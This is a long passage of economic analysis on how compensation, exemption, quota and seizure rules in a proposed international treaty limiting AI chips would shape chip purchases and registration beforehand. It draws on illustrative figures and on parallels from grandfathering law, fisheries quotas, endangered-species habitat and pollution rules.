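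Suppose a firm could use 1,000 chips to train a model that earns $10 million a year. Without a treaty, better models replace it after one year. With a treaty, nobody may train a replacement, so the model earns $10 million a year for five years. A 20% chance of a treaty then raises the model's expected earnings from $10 million to $18 million, an increase of $8,000 per chip. These figures are invented and assume that no free model is as good. If one were, the firm would gain little.

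The exemption could also raise demand for chips. A firm that lacks enough chips to finish a model in time might buy more, even if it expected no relief for the chips themselves.

A rush to train models would do more harm than a rush to buy chips. Scher and colleagues argue that governments must act before anyone trains a dangerous system, because afterwards they would have to control its use as well as the training of new ones. They judged in 2025 that running existing models posed little risk of this kind. If a treaty gave companies a reason to train models sooner, that judgement could be out of date by the time the treaty took effect. Exempting only models trained before an earlier date would weaken the incentive, but a government could not recall a newer model once its developer had published it.

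### Why an exemption can be efficient

Exemptions also have a respectable economic defence. Shavell (2008), in *On Optimal Legal Change, Past Behavior, and Grandfathering*, imagines a factory that installed a smoke scrubber five years ago to meet the rules of the time. A cheaper and more effective scrubber has since come on the market, and any new factory should install it. The old factory perhaps shouldn't, because it would have to pay for a second scrubber when its first already removes much of the smoke.

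In his numerical example, a firm's existing safety device leaves a 7% chance of an accident that would cause $700,000 of harm, for an expected cost of $49,000. A new device costs $20,000 and lowers the chance to 5%. Buying it would bring the total expected cost to $55,000, so the firm should keep the old device. If an accident would instead cause $900,000 of harm, the best new device costs $22,000 and lowers the chance to 4%. The firm should then switch, because the total falls from $63,000 to $58,000. The cost of removing the old device or halting production strengthens the case for exemption, while high maintenance costs or a good resale value for the old device weaken it.

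Chip owners mostly cannot cite past compliance as a reason for exemption, because no earlier rule required them to have their clusters monitored. Shavell argues that installing a scrubber in a factory that never had one brings the same benefit as installing one in a new factory. The only remaining reason to exempt the old factory is that adapting it may cost more than including a scrubber in the plans for a new one.

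Suppose, for illustration, that monitoring prevents $5,000 of expected harm per chip. The equipment costs $1,000 per chip in a data centre under construction and $6,000 in one already running. It would then be efficient to monitor new chips and exempt old ones. If old chips already had weaker monitoring that prevented $3,000 of the harm, better equipment would prevent only $2,000 more, so exempting them would be efficient even if the refit cost only $2,500 per chip.

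Past compliance could therefore matter in a staged treaty. Scher and colleagues expect that chips may eventually contain secure mechanisms that let inspectors monitor them remotely. If a later stage required these mechanisms in all new chips, owners who already had inspectors and cameras on site would have a fair case for keeping their old chips.

Shavell's argument applies only to durable precautions, such as equipment or the position of a building, and not to behaviour that people can easily change, such as how often they inspect a tank for leaks. For chips, this suggests treating location and use differently. A data centre is expensive to move, and the MIRI draft lets the largest ones stay where they are. Owners can much more easily change what they run on their chips. A new chip under the same restrictions would also lose the $12,000 that the example chip loses under monitoring, so that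 loss is no reason to favour old chips. Clusters designed for training are a partial exception, since their owners might have to rebuild the connections between chips before using them efficiently for something else.

Shavell also disputes how far Kaplow's case against relief extends. He thinks it holds where owners must pay for all the harm they cause, since they will then make the right choice about old equipment without an exemption. But a standard that everyone must meet can force some owners to make changes that cost more than they are worth. A consolidation treaty would set such a standard. Making owners pay for harm would be a poor substitute, because no company could pay for the sort of catastrophe the treaty is meant to prevent.

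His main analysis takes as given which firms are already in the industry when the rule changes. When he drops that assumption, he finds that a firm might enter early just to qualify for the exemption. This would draw too many firms into harmful activities, so he concludes that exemptions are desirable less often than his main analysis implies.

### When buyers expect the exemption

The $30,000 chip in the earlier example earns $12,000 before the treaty date and is then worth $20,000 without a treaty or $8,000 under monitoring. If the treaty instead exempted existing chips from every restriction, the chip could be worth $28,000, because some customers would still want an unrestricted chip and nobody could acquire another. With a 20% chance of a treaty, the chip's expected value would be $12,000 + 0.8 × $20,000 + 0.2 × $28,000, or $33,600, compared with $32,000 under full compensation.

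| Chance of a treaty | No relief | Full compensation | Exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $30,800 | $32,000 | $32,800 |
| 20% | $29,600 | $32,000 | $33,600 |
| 50% | $26,000 | $32,000 | $36,000 |

Full compensation makes the owner indifferent to the treaty, whereas the exemption makes the owner $8,000 per chip better off if the treaty comes. Exempt chips therefore become more attractive as the treaty becomes more likely. The exemption could help a government politically, because a firm with a million exempt chips would gain $8 billion from the treaty and might support it. But the firm would also have a reason to buy chips faster as negotiations progressed.

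A one-in-ten chance of exemption is enough to make a chip worth buying, because an exempt chip is worth $20,000 more under the treaty than a monitored one. The chance of full compensation would have to be at least one in six to justify the same purchase.

The extra $8,000 depends on exempt chips being scarce, and each purchase makes them less so. Suppose an exempt chip is worth $28,000 when there are 10 million of them and $1,000 less for each further million. At 18 million, each chip would be worth $20,000, and the exemption would be no better for its owner than full compensation. Restrictions on resale could also lower the value, since an owner with little need for unmonitored computing could not sell the chip to someone who needed it more.

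With compensation, the public budget separately limits how many chips can be covered, because a finance ministry would probably object to paying an extra $9.6 billion for 800,000 more chips. Exempting the same chips would add nothing to public spending, but the public would get a weaker treaty that left those chips unmonitored. If their owners could network them, the chips could complete more than sixty training runs of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP every day. This harm is harder to measure than a payment, and no ministry has to include it in its accounts.

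Still, a general exemption for existing chips seems unlikely. Scher and colleagues argue that existing chips must be found even if new production soon outnumbers them, because the danger depends on how many chips are unmonitored. A government that accepted this reasoning would see little value in a treaty that covered only new chips. The more chips firms bought in hope of an exemption, the less willing it would be to grant one. Narrower exemptions, such as for hospitals or military data centres, seem more plausible and could encourage owners who expected to qualify to buy chips.

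### Trucks, power stations and refrigerants

American truck buyers have faced a similar choice. In January 2001, the US Environmental Protection Agency set strict pollution limits for new heavy diesel engines, starting with the 2007 model year. Trucks with older engines could stay on the road, and hauliers had years to plan a last purchase of these cheaper, more familiar trucks. Dealers sold about 284,000 of the heaviest trucks in 2006 and about 151,000 in 2007.

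Demand for freight also weakened in 2007, so the new limits explain only part of that fall. Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins (2018), in *Anticipation and Environmental Regulation*, focused on the months around the deadline and found that sales rose beforehand and fell by a similar amount afterwards. This suggests that hauliers were mostly buying trucks earlier than planned, rather than buying more of them.

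This is good evidence that companies will hurry to buy expensive equipment before a rule that exempts what they already own, but it may be a poor guide to the size of the effect on chips. A haulier who missed the deadline could still buy a truck that did the same job for several thousand dollars more, whereas a chip buyer who missed the exemption date could get an unrestricted chip only from another owner. Chip buyers might therefore bring forward several years of purchases, and some would buy chips they would not otherwise want. But hauliers knew the date and the rule, while chip buyers can only guess whether there will be a treaty at all.

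The Clean Air Act of 1970 exempted existing power plants from the stricter standards it set for new ones. Shavell reports that many of the older plants, mostly coal-fired, were still running nearly four decades later and caused most of the air pollution from American power plants. A plant could lose its exemption if a major modification significantly raised its emissions, but he thinks the rules let owners modify old plants too much and keep the exemption too long.

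These old plants might have stayed open without the exemption, because a working power station is often cheaper to run than to replace. In *Differential Environmental Regulation*, Nelson, Tietenberg and Donihue (1993) tried to isolate the exemption's effect using data on 44 American utilities from 1969 to 1983. They estimated that stricter rules for new plants raised the average age of generating equipment by about three years, but did not find a significant rise in emissions as a result.

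Exempt chips would wear out sooner than power stations, which would limit the problem if each chip's exemption ended when the chip wore out. If the exemption belonged to the data centre, the owner could replace the chips one by one and keep an unmonitored cluster indefinitely. A rule that ended the exemption after a major upgrade could discourage upgrades that had no effect on how dangerous the chips were. Shavell gives the example of a factory that decides not to build a staff canteen because the spending would take it over the limit for modifications. A data-centre owner might similarly put off installing a better cooling system.

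Refrigerants offer a closer parallel to quotas. HCFCs, which include the HCFC-22 made in the waste-gas factories, damage the ozone layer. In September 2007, the parties to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phases out such chemicals, agreed to end most HCFC use in developing countries sooner than planned. They set each country's limits as percentages of its average output and consumption in 2009 and 2010, so producers learned more than a year in advance which years would count.

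Developing countries had a large incentive to raise production in 2009 and 2010. Under the agreed timetable, a country could produce 100% of its baseline each year in 2013 and 2014, 90% from 2015 to 2019, 65% from 2020 to 2024 and 32.5% from 2025 to 2029. Making one extra tonne in both 2009 and 2010 raised the baseline by one tonne, which allowed the country to produce about 11 more tonnes in total over the phase-out. However, the treaty's fund for helping factories convert would not pay for production capacity installed after the September 2007 agreement.

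It is much less clear whether countries took advantage. Demand for air conditioners was growing quickly in developing countries, so HCFC output would probably have risen in 2009 and 2010 under any rule. All developing countries also had the same baseline years, so there is no similar group to compare them with. The case is more useful as a warning about design than as evidence of how strongly producers respond. The truck market is better evidence of producers' response, because sales there fell right after a known deadline.

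### Rights based on past activity

Fisheries managers have tried to avoid this problem by basing quotas on past catches. *Allocation and Uncertainty* (Nash 2009) describes two races that can occur when a government is about to limit access to a resource. People already compete to catch as many fish as they can. If they learn that future quotas will depend on their catches, they also compete for the quotas, and buy boats and equipment that the fish alone would not justify.

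He recommends what he calls retrospective allocation, which bases rights on activity from before anyone knew it would count. An American fishery council used it for halibut and sablefish. Owners and lessees of boats qualified if the boats had legally landed either fish in 1988, 1989 or 1990, and their shares depended on landings between 1984 and 1990. The government issued the rule in 1993, and some owners who had missed the qualifying years sued, arguing that the law required the council to consider who was fishing at the time of the decision. In *Alliance Against IFQs v. Brown* (1996), a federal appeals court upheld the rule, reasoning that counting later years would have encouraged people to invest in boats just to get quotas, in a fishery that already had too many boats.

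The rule was unfair to some people. Nash points out that an owner who fished there from 1984 to 1987, worked elsewhere for three years and returned in 1991 would have received nothing, while someone who fished there only in 1989 would have received a share. He accepts some unfairness because a rule announced in advance would also produce arbitrary winners and would encourage overfishing.

Retrospective allocation works best the first time. Nash expects that once people have seen it, some will guess which years might count and increase their activity in advance, while others will lobby for years that suit them. He suggests that governments make guessing harder by varying the years unpredictably from one scheme to the next, while always rewarding activity that is useful in itself. For example, they might use the three years before the scheme in one fishery and an earlier five-year period in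 another. Using fewer years makes it more expensive to prepare for every possibility, but also makes the rule more likely to exclude someone who had an unusual year.

An auction would avoid the race, because past activity would earn nobody any rights. Nash finds that auctions are also better at getting permits to those who value them most. He prefers retrospective allocation where existing users have a good claim to protection, which he thinks is more likely in a fishing community than among companies in a large industry. By that standard, cloud companies would have a fairly weak claim to free rights.

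### States competing for computing quotas

No draft treaty appears to divide permitted computing among states by their past holdings, but negotiators could easily adopt that method if they agreed on a global limit. A larger quota would be a real gain for a state because it would come out of other states' shares, whereas domestic compensation only moves money within the state.

Suppose the world has K chips, a state has k of them, and a treaty lets T chips operate. If quotas are proportional to holdings, the state may operate Tk/K chips. Buying one more chip raises its quota by

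(T/K)(1 − k/K)

Suppose there are 20 million chips and the treaty lets 10 million operate. A state with 1% of the chips gains the right to operate about half a chip for each one it adds. A state with half of the chips gains only a quarter of a chip, because much of the increase comes out of its own share. If the right to operate a chip is worth $12,000 and the chance of a treaty is 20%, the expected gain per added chip is about $1,190 for the small state and $600 for the large one. Either gain exceeds the example chip's $400 shortfall, so the chip is worth buying.

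These gains disappear when every state does the same. If all of them bought 10% more chips, they would spend $60 billion and end up with the same quotas as before. The extra chips would be useful until the treaty began, but after that they would only add to the number that had to sit idle. States might foresee this and still buy, since any state that held back would lose part of its share.

A baseline from before the negotiations would remove the incentive, because chips a state bought now would not change its quota. But this is harder to do for AI chips than for fish, because firms are buying chips so quickly that even a baseline one year old would leave out a large part of what owners held. It would also favour countries that started early. Saudi Arabia and Abu Dhabi, which have planned much of their capacity for later years, would want a recent baseline or credit for data centres under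 construction.

American export controls have limited China's access to the best chips, and China would object that a baseline from those years would carry the controls' effects into the treaty. It might argue for quotas based on population or the size of its economy, while the United States would prefer to count chips. Under the MIRI draft, each would have a veto on the Executive Council, so neither could impose its formula. Smaller states would not have a veto, and the two largest chip holders might well agree on baseline years that suited them both and disadvantaged the others.

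Nash's suggestion of varying the years unpredictably would be hard to apply to a treaty. A national regulator can choose its criteria privately and then announce them, but states would have to agree to a formula they had all examined. They could still choose years that had already passed. But to discourage buying during the negotiations, they would have to rule out later years at the start, before settling how to use the earlier ones. Under a staged treaty, states would also expect each stage's quotas to influence the next stage's, so even if the first baseline surprised them, later ones might not.

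Letting each state choose its own best years would bring the problem back. The EPA similarly let factories calculate their past emissions from any two of the previous ten years, and a court accepted that this covered the normal business cycle. But chip holdings grow every year, so nearly every state would choose the two most recent years, when buyers were most likely to have had the treaty in mind.

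Quotas could also depend on how owners had used their chips. When the United States began trading permits for sulphur dioxide in the 1990s, it based each power station's allocation on the fuel it had burned from 1985 to 1987, multiplied by its emission rate in 1985 or by a standard rate, whichever was lower. Plants that exceeded the standard rate therefore got no extra permits for doing so. A computing quota could similarly give credit for chips that had served customers and none for chips that had sat in storage or trained the largest models. However, inspectors would have trouble checking how an unmonitored chip had been used two years earlier, whereas utilities already kept records of the fuel they burned.

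Past holdings would be easier to check, but still not easy. A state that wanted a larger quota would have reason to declare its chips rather than hide them, which would help inspectors because finding hidden chips is otherwise one of their hardest tasks. But the state would also have reason to claim chips it had never owned. Inspectors could count the chips still in use, but they would have to rely on sales records from manufacturers and distributors for chips that had since failed or changed hands. Those records would list smuggled chips under the wrong country or omit them.

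## What owners do when no compensation is expected

"No compensation" can mean that owners keep their chips but bear the loss from having to use them under monitoring, or that the state seizes the chips and pays nothing. If extra chips harm nobody, firms buy about the right number under the first rule and too few under the second. Under either rule, owners also have reason to act before the treaty takes effect, sometimes in ways that would weaken it.

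### Restricting a chip or seizing it

At the treaty date, the $30,000 example chip is worth $20,000 if there is no treaty and $8,000 if a treaty places it under monitoring. With a 20% chance of a treaty, a buyer who expects to keep the chip and receive no compensation values it at $29,600. That is also its value to society, because the owner bears the whole loss from the treaty's ban on some uses.

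Now suppose the state would seize the chip without payment and keep using it for permitted work. The chip would still provide $8,000 of value, but the owner would get none of it. Its expected value to a buyer falls to $28,000, while its value to society stays at $29,600.

This gap doesn't change the decision about the example chip, which isn't worth buying in either case. But a slightly better chip that earns $1,000 more before the treaty date would be worth $30,600 to society, so someone should buy it. A buyer who fears seizure would value it at only $29,000 and turn it down, which would cost society $600.

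In the land model, zero payment was efficient because building a road destroys whatever the owner built. A seized chip still works, so that result does not carry over. An owner who expects seizure buys chips until

(1−q)V′(k) + qC′(k) = p

The efficient condition replaces C′(k) with S′(k), the monitored value of one more chip. The two terms are equal if the state pays the monitored value of each chip it takes. Paying the example chip's monitored value of $8,000 brings its expected value back to $29,600. If the state destroyed the chips instead, they would be worth nothing to anyone after the treaty, and zero payment would be efficient again.

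The state would have to measure that value by the chip's best permitted use, which may not be its owner's use. A chip in a training cluster might be worth $3,000 to the company that built the cluster and $8,000 to a hospital. The open-market price of monitored chips would be a reasonable guide, although a government buying millions of them would have reason to argue for a lower price. At $8,000 each, ten million chips would cost the government $80 billion, but it would receive chips worth the same amount.

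### Harm from extra chips

These calculations ignore the dangers chips create for other people. One danger is that extra chips would shorten breakout time, the time a state would need to build dangerous AI after deciding to break the treaty. Scher and colleagues think breakout might take a decade or more if governments had dismantled the chips and the industry that makes them. They accept a shorter time because they expect strong verification and a willingness to enforce the treaty to be enough.

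Buying more chips does much more harm in a state that has few, because each added chip shortens breakout time by more. Suppose a dangerous training run would take a million chips 100 days, and the work divides evenly among them. Adding 80,000 chips would shorten the run by about 7 days. A state with 100,000 chips would need 1,000 days for the same run, and adding 8,000 would shorten it by 74 days.

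Better training methods could shorten the time further. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, the 100-day run would take the same chips about 33 days a year later and 11 days the year after. A chip could then become more dangerous while its market price fell.

If H is the expected harm from one more chip, the efficient level of buying is where

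(1−q)V′(k) + qS′(k) − H = p

A charge of H on each purchase makes buyers take H into account, which no form of compensation does. Suppose a successful breach of the treaty would cause $100 trillion of damage, roughly a year of world output, and 800,000 extra chips would raise the chance of such a breach by about 1 in 42,000. The expected harm would be $3,000 per chip if a treaty came, so at a 20% chance of a treaty, H would be $600. The efficient charge would then be $600, and the example chip's value to society would be $29,000.

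If the extra chips raised the chance of a breach by ten times as much, the charge would be $6,000. Nobody can estimate such a small probability to within a factor of ten, so this argument supports having a charge more than it supports any particular amount. The calculation also leaves out harm from unmonitored chips if there is never a treaty, which supporters of a treaty might consider the larger danger.

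A government could instead charge owners $3,000 per chip when the treaty begins. A buyer who saw a 20% chance of a treaty would respond as they would to a $600 charge at purchase. But the later charge would give owners a reason not to declare their chips, so charging at purchase is better.

### Reasons to want more chips

Chips may also benefit people who don't pay for them. Customers often value a service at more than its price, and companies can learn from each other's products. If no treaty came, $500 of benefit to other people after the treaty date would make up the example chip's $400 shortfall. With the $600 harm included, the benefit would have to be $1,250. A government that charged for the harm and ignored the benefit could therefore discourage useful purchases. However, some of a new chip's earnings may come from business taken from rivals, which would make its value to society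 less than its owner's earnings suggest.

Buyers may also misjudge the chance of a treaty. Kaplow notes that an asset's value can change whenever the probability of a reform changes, even if the reform never happens. Each percentage point of treaty probability lowers the example chip's value by $120. If buyers think the chance is 20% when it is 5%, they value the chip at $29,600 and turn it down, though it is worth $31,400.

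Compensation could correct this mistake, because a buyer who expects to recover three quarters of the loss behaves as if the chance of a treaty were 5%. Full compensation would make buyers act as if there were no chance of a treaty, but even that would be closer to the truth than how they act without compensation. The government would have to know that buyers were too pessimistic, though, because compensation would make the error worse if they were too optimistic. Buyers who ignore a real 4% chance of a treaty overvalue each chip by $480, and only a charge could correct that.

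Optimism is probably the more common error, since the treaty looked remote in late 2026. Pessimism could quickly become more common if negotiations began, especially if firms overreacted to early proposals that governments later dropped.

### Forests that owners cut early

Owners who cannot avoid a loss from a coming rule may try to get more out of an asset before the rule takes effect. The US Endangered Species Act of 1973 gave landowners a reason to do this. If a protected species lived on someone's land, the owner could not damage its habitat and received no compensation. Identical land without the species was not restricted in this way, so an owner could legally cut down the trees before any animals moved in.

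Lueck and Michael (2003), in *Preemptive Habitat Destruction Under the Endangered Species Act*, studied the red-cockaded woodpecker, which nests in old pines. Under guidelines issued in 1985, a single colony could cost a landowner $30,000 to $200,000 in timber. In their model, the owner cuts early if

γδ(B<sub>D</sub> − B<sub>A</sub>) > C<sub>D</sub>

Here γ is the chance that woodpeckers arrive, δ the chance that the government then finds them, B<sub>D</sub> − B<sub>A</sub> the owner's loss if the government restricts the land, and C<sub>D</sub> the cost of cutting early. If an owner saw a 10% chance of a $100,000 loss, cutting early would be worthwhile if it cost less than $10,000.

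Lueck and Michael tested the model on 1,199 private forest plots in North Carolina, which government surveyors visited in 1984–85 and again in 1989–90. They measured risk by counting the known woodpecker colonies within 5, 10 and 15 miles of each plot, and allowed for the trees' age, species and value. With no colonies within 15 miles, a 50-year-old stand had a 44.1% chance of being cut during the period. With 171 colonies, about the average for the area with the most woodpeckers, the chance was 50.9%. Trees were also cut 2.5 to 3.3 years younger, on average, in areas with many colonies than in areas with few. Lueck and Michael suspect that a few owners cut decades early while most changed nothing.

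The 5-mile count had no statistically significant effect, perhaps because some of the nearest plots were already under restrictions. The other two counts had significant effects, though the tests were one-tailed, which makes significance easier to reach. Woodpeckers were concentrated in the Sandhills, so another difference between that region and the rest of the coastal plain could explain part of the result. However, Lueck and Michael (2004) found little sign of early cutting in data from the 1990s, when the government had relaxed its demands. A permanent difference between the regions would probably still have affected cutting then.

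Other studies of the same woodpecker found broadly similar results. *Endangered Species and Timber Harvesting* (Zhang) found that owners near known or perceived habitat were more likely to cut timber and clear the whole stand. *Preemptive Habitat Destruction and the Endangered Species Act* (Michael 1998) found that industrial owners responded to the risk and other private owners did not. Most large chip owners are companies that plan their investments closely, so they may behave more like the industrial timber owners.

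Early cutting may have removed enough habitat for 25 to 76 woodpecker colonies, according to Lueck and Michael. They could not tell whether the law destroyed more habitat than it saved, because it also stopped owners from cutting trees where woodpeckers already lived. Owners may have lost little timber income, since southern pine can be cut profitably at 30 to 35 years, so most of the harm from early cutting was probably the loss of old forest.

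### Coal burned before a pollution limit

The "green paradox" is a similar prediction about fossil fuels. If a government announces a future limit on pollution, then before it takes effect, fuel owners may sell more, which lowers prices and increases pollution. *Should we be Worried about the Green Paradox?* (Di Maria, Lange and van der Werf, 2012) tested this on the US Acid Rain Program, which Congress passed in 1990 and which limited sulphur dioxide from 263 older generating units from 1995. The theory predicted that between those dates coal would become cheaper and the affected plants would burn more of it, especially high-sulphur coal.

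Only the first prediction clearly held. The price of coal for immediate delivery averaged 9% less in 1990–92 than in 1987–89, and the discount for high-sulphur coal grew by about 40%. But the price estimate has no comparison group, and much of the fall had happened by 1990. The law didn't pass until late that year, although the president had proposed it in 1989.

Affected plants did not burn more coal overall than other plants in the same states. But affected plants that bought over 40% of their coal on the spot market increased their use by about 14–17% relative to other affected plants. Contrary to the third prediction, affected plants bought cleaner coal on the spot market from 1991, apparently to prepare for the limit. This shift was stronger in states whose regulators had to approve a plant's compliance plan in advance.

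Di Maria and colleagues suggest that the response was weak because many plants already ran near full capacity, long-term contracts fixed much of their coal supply, and four years was too short to justify expanding an old plant. They warn that fuel users could respond more when a limit is further in the future and demand is growing.

Chip owners would also have limited room to speed up their use of chips before a treaty. Unused computing time is lost, whereas coal left in the ground can be burned later, so chip owners already have reason to keep their chips busy. They could still run them harder, at the expense of more wear. Suppose this earned an extra $900 per chip but reduced the chip's value at the treaty date by 5%, a loss of $1,000 without a treaty and $400 with one. Running the chip harder would lose money if a treaty were impossible, but it would be profitable if a treaty had a 20%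 chance, because the expected loss in value would then be $880.

A rush to finish large training runs before the ban would matter more for safety. As with the forests, a few owners making large changes could cause most of the damage. Compensating owners fully for their chips, but for nothing else, would not remove the incentive to rush.

### Moving chips out of reach

Owners could also move chips to a country outside the treaty, or install new ones there. Suppose the example chip would be worth $15,000 abroad after moving costs. With a 20% chance of a treaty, its expected value would be $31,000, so the firm would buy it even if it expected no compensation. The firm would buy at any value abroad above $10,000. A strict rule in one country might therefore change where firms put their chips more than how many they buy.

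The government would have to pay the owner $7,000 to keep such a chip at home, where it is worth $8,000 under monitoring. If every owner could move their chips abroad, this payment would not encourage extra purchases, because the option of moving had already made the chip worth $31,000. But universities and hospitals usually can't move their computing abroad, so offering them the payment too would give them a new reason to buy.

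The value of chips abroad depends on how many states join the treaty and how firmly they act against those that don't. Under the MIRI draft, only treaty members could own or operate AI chips that might lead to superintelligence if left unsupervised. Scher and colleagues expect that the United States and China could bring in nearly all other states. Buyers who believed this would see little value in moving chips abroad. With a looser coalition, a firm could reasonably expect some country to welcome its chips.

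### Cooperation with registration

The MIRI draft requires each state to submit a register of its large clusters and update it at least every 90 days. The register must list each cluster's location and the type, number and connections of its chips, with serial numbers where available. Much of this information would have to come from owners. Seizure without payment gives them the least reason to cooperate, because an owner who registers a chip keeps none of its value, compared with $8,000 under a rule that only restricts chips.

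Scher and colleagues expect some owners to refuse to hand over their chips voluntarily, and they think the United States and China would suspect each other of hiding chips even if both were honest. A government that offered owners no compensation would need more inspections and heavier penalties to find the smaller clusters, and it might still struggle to convince other states that its register was complete.

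Even a survey done before a rule takes effect can change what owners do. Reason's *Woodpecker Massacre* (2006) reports that landowners in Boiling Spring Lakes, North Carolina, cut down mature pines when federal officials told residents they were looking for woodpecker habitat to protect. Reason is a libertarian magazine that often criticises regulation, but the episode fits the studies of early cutting. If a government began registering chips years before a treaty, some owners might likewise expect restrictions and move their chips while they still could.

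In 1995 the US government tried to reduce landowners' fears with the Safe Harbor programme. Owners agreed to protect the woodpeckers they already had, and in return the government promised not to restrict their land further if more arrived. Governments could similarly promise chip owners that registering early would never lead to worse terms than registering late. This would cost little, but it would work only if owners believed that later governments would keep the promise.

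### Comparing the rules

The table ranks the rules by what the $30,000 example chip is worth to a buyer who believes the government will apply them. If extra chips do no harm, the efficient value is $29,600 at a 20% chance of a treaty and $26,000 at 50%. If each extra chip does $3,000 of harm under a treaty, the efficient values fall to $29,000 and $24,500. The exemption figures include the value of owning a scarce unmonitored chip. The figures exclude the option of moving the chip abroad, which would raise the values in the lower rows.

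| Rule | What this chip leaves its owner with under a treaty | Expected value at a 20% chance | Expected value at a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment that restores the purchase price | $30,000 | $34,000 | $37,000 |
| Exemption from every restriction | $28,000 | $33,600 | $36,000 |
| Full compensation, or a forced sale at $20,000 | $20,000 | $32,000 | $32,000 |
| Compensation for half of the loss | $14,000 | $30,800 | $29,000 |
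| Compensation for one sixth of the loss | $10,000 | $30,000 | $27,000 |
| Full compensation, with a levy at purchase equal to its expected value | $20,000 | $29,600 | $26,000 |
| Fixed payment that does not depend on purchases | $8,000 | $29,600 | $26,000 |
| Seizure with payment of the monitored value | $8,000 | $29,600 | $26,000 |
| No payment, and the owner keeps the monitored chip | $8,000 | $29,600 | $26,000 |
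| No payment, with a charge at purchase for expected harm | $8,000 | $29,000 | $24,500 |
| Seizure without payment | $0 | $28,000 | $22,000 |

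## Chip supply, prices and obsolescence

In the land model, an owner who decides to build more can buy the bricks without changing their price. Buying more AI chips can raise their price, because only a few manufacturers make advanced chips and they often cannot increase output at short notice. This scarcity limits overbuilding most when a treaty is close. Chips also lose value much faster than land, so full compensation for a chip several years from now may not be worth much today. Obsolescence therefore limits overbuilding most when a treaty is far off.

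### When extra orders raise the price

In the worked example, full compensation acts like an 8% discount on the $30,000 price, and firms might buy 8% more chips if manufacturers could supply them. If manufacturers can't easily increase output, competition among buyers raises the price, which cancels part of the discount.

The result depends on two elasticities. The demand elasticity, ε, is the percentage by which purchases rise when the cost to buyers falls by 1%. The supply elasticity, η, is the percentage by which output rises when the price rises by 1%. Suppose compensation is worth a share s of the price, and the price then rises by a share x. The cost to buyers has fallen by s − x, so they want ε(s − x) more chips, while manufacturers make ηx more. The price settles where the two are equal:

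ε(s − x) = ηx, so x = εs / (ε + η)

If ε is 1 and η is 0.2, the price rises by 8%/1.2, or 6.7%, and output rises by a fifth of that, or 1.3%. If η is 2 instead, the price rises by 2.7% and output by 5.3%. These elasticities are assumptions, since there appears to be no published estimate for AI chips. The table applies them to the $290 billion a year that the four largest cloud firms may be paying Nvidia.

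| Supply elasticity | Rise in price | Rise in output | Extra paid for the same chips | Spent on additional chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0% | 0% | $23 billion | $0 |
| 0.2 | 6.7% | 1.3% | $19 billion | $4 billion |
| 1 | 4.0% | 4.0% | $12 billion | $12 billion |
| 2 | 2.7% | 5.3% | $8 billion | $15 billion |

With a demand elasticity of 1, total spending rises by about $23 billion in every row. A jump in spending before a treaty would therefore not prove that firms were overbuilding, because higher prices could account for most of it.

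When η is 0.2, the example chip's price rises by $2,000 to $32,000, which is what the chip is worth to a buyer who expects full compensation. The buyer therefore only breaks even, and Nvidia and its suppliers collect most of the benefit the government meant for chip owners. But if firms would otherwise buy ten million chips, they buy about 133,000 extra instead of 800,000, and the expected waste falls from roughly $960 million to $160 million. Any danger from extra chips falls in the same proportion.

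The higher price also affects buyers who expect no compensation. If only half of demand comes from countries that have promised compensation, the price rises by 3.3%. Buyers in those countries order 4.7% more chips, everyone else orders 3.3% fewer, and the world total grows by only 0.7%. When supply is tight, one government's promise would mostly draw chips away from other countries.

### How quickly output could grow

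Packaging, the step that joins an AI processor and the stacks of fast memory it needs into a single unit, is one of the main bottlenecks in chip supply. The Taiwanese company TSMC does most of this work, using a method called CoWoS. According to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*, TSMC may raise its packaging prices by up to 20%, though it has not confirmed this. Packaging equipment that used to arrive in three to six months now takes as long as eight. Nvidia's Blackwell chips also reportedly take three to four times as long to test as the previous generation, and the next generation could take seven times as long. If buyers placed extra orders because they expected a treaty within six months, TSMC probably could not install new equipment in time to fill them.

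Over two or three years, output could grow much more. Tom's Hardware cites industry estimates that TSMC can package just over 106,000 wafers (the discs on which chips are made) a month in 2026 and aims for 227,000 in 2027. TecnoAndroid's *TSMC CoWoS* reports a slower expansion, from 130,000 at the end of 2026 to 260,000 at the end of 2028. It adds that Intel's rival method could provide the equivalent of another 40,000 to 45,000 a month in 2028.

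These plans do not show that the supply elasticity is high, because TSMC is expanding to meet demand it already sees. The elasticity measures how much further it would expand if prices rose by a few per cent more.

The processors and memory are scarce as well. In March 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis expected TSMC to fall short of demand for at least two years, according to The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines*. AI companies can gain some capacity by outbidding phone makers. SemiAnalysis calculated that a quarter of the advanced wafers meant for smartphones could instead yield about 700,000 of Nvidia's Rubin chips. But those chips would still need high-bandwidth memory, which takes about three times as much wafer capacity as ordinary memory. In early 2026 contract prices for two common kinds of memory were heading for four and five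 times their level a year earlier, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. Server makers raised their prices by more than their costs had risen, and some cloud operators delayed or abandoned projects.

Buyers also need data-centre space to run their chips. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates that an AI data centre takes about 24 months from approval to first operation in the United States and about 22 in the United Arab Emirates. Microsoft's capital spending in the September quarter fell $5.5 billion short of its forecast because some of its partners delivered data-centre space late, according to ServerNews' *Microsoft увеличила срок службы ЦОД до 25 лет*. By November the main obstacles in the United States were shifting towards finance and local opposition, Mint reports. If these slowed construction, chips might become easier to buy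 while space to run them remained just as hard to find.

A firm would rarely profit from buying chips it has no site for and storing them until the government paid compensation. In storage, the example chip would not earn the $12,000 it otherwise earns before the treaty date, so even with full compensation it would be worth only $20,000, far below its price. A lack of power and buildings therefore limits overbuilding much as a lack of chips does.

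Rents suggest that buyers already want more chips than they can get. In mid-October 2026 one index put the rent for an H100 at $2.74 an hour in actual transactions, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). A chip rented out all year at that rate would bring in $24,000, which is more than the $18,500 that used H100s were selling for in March, according to *DumpsterCluster* (Cao, Guo and colleagues, 2026). That gap is large, even though the rent also has to cover electricity, buildings, networking and idle time, and used prices may have risen since March. Where sellers ration chips instead of raising prices enough to clear the queue, an 8% discount only makes the queue longer.

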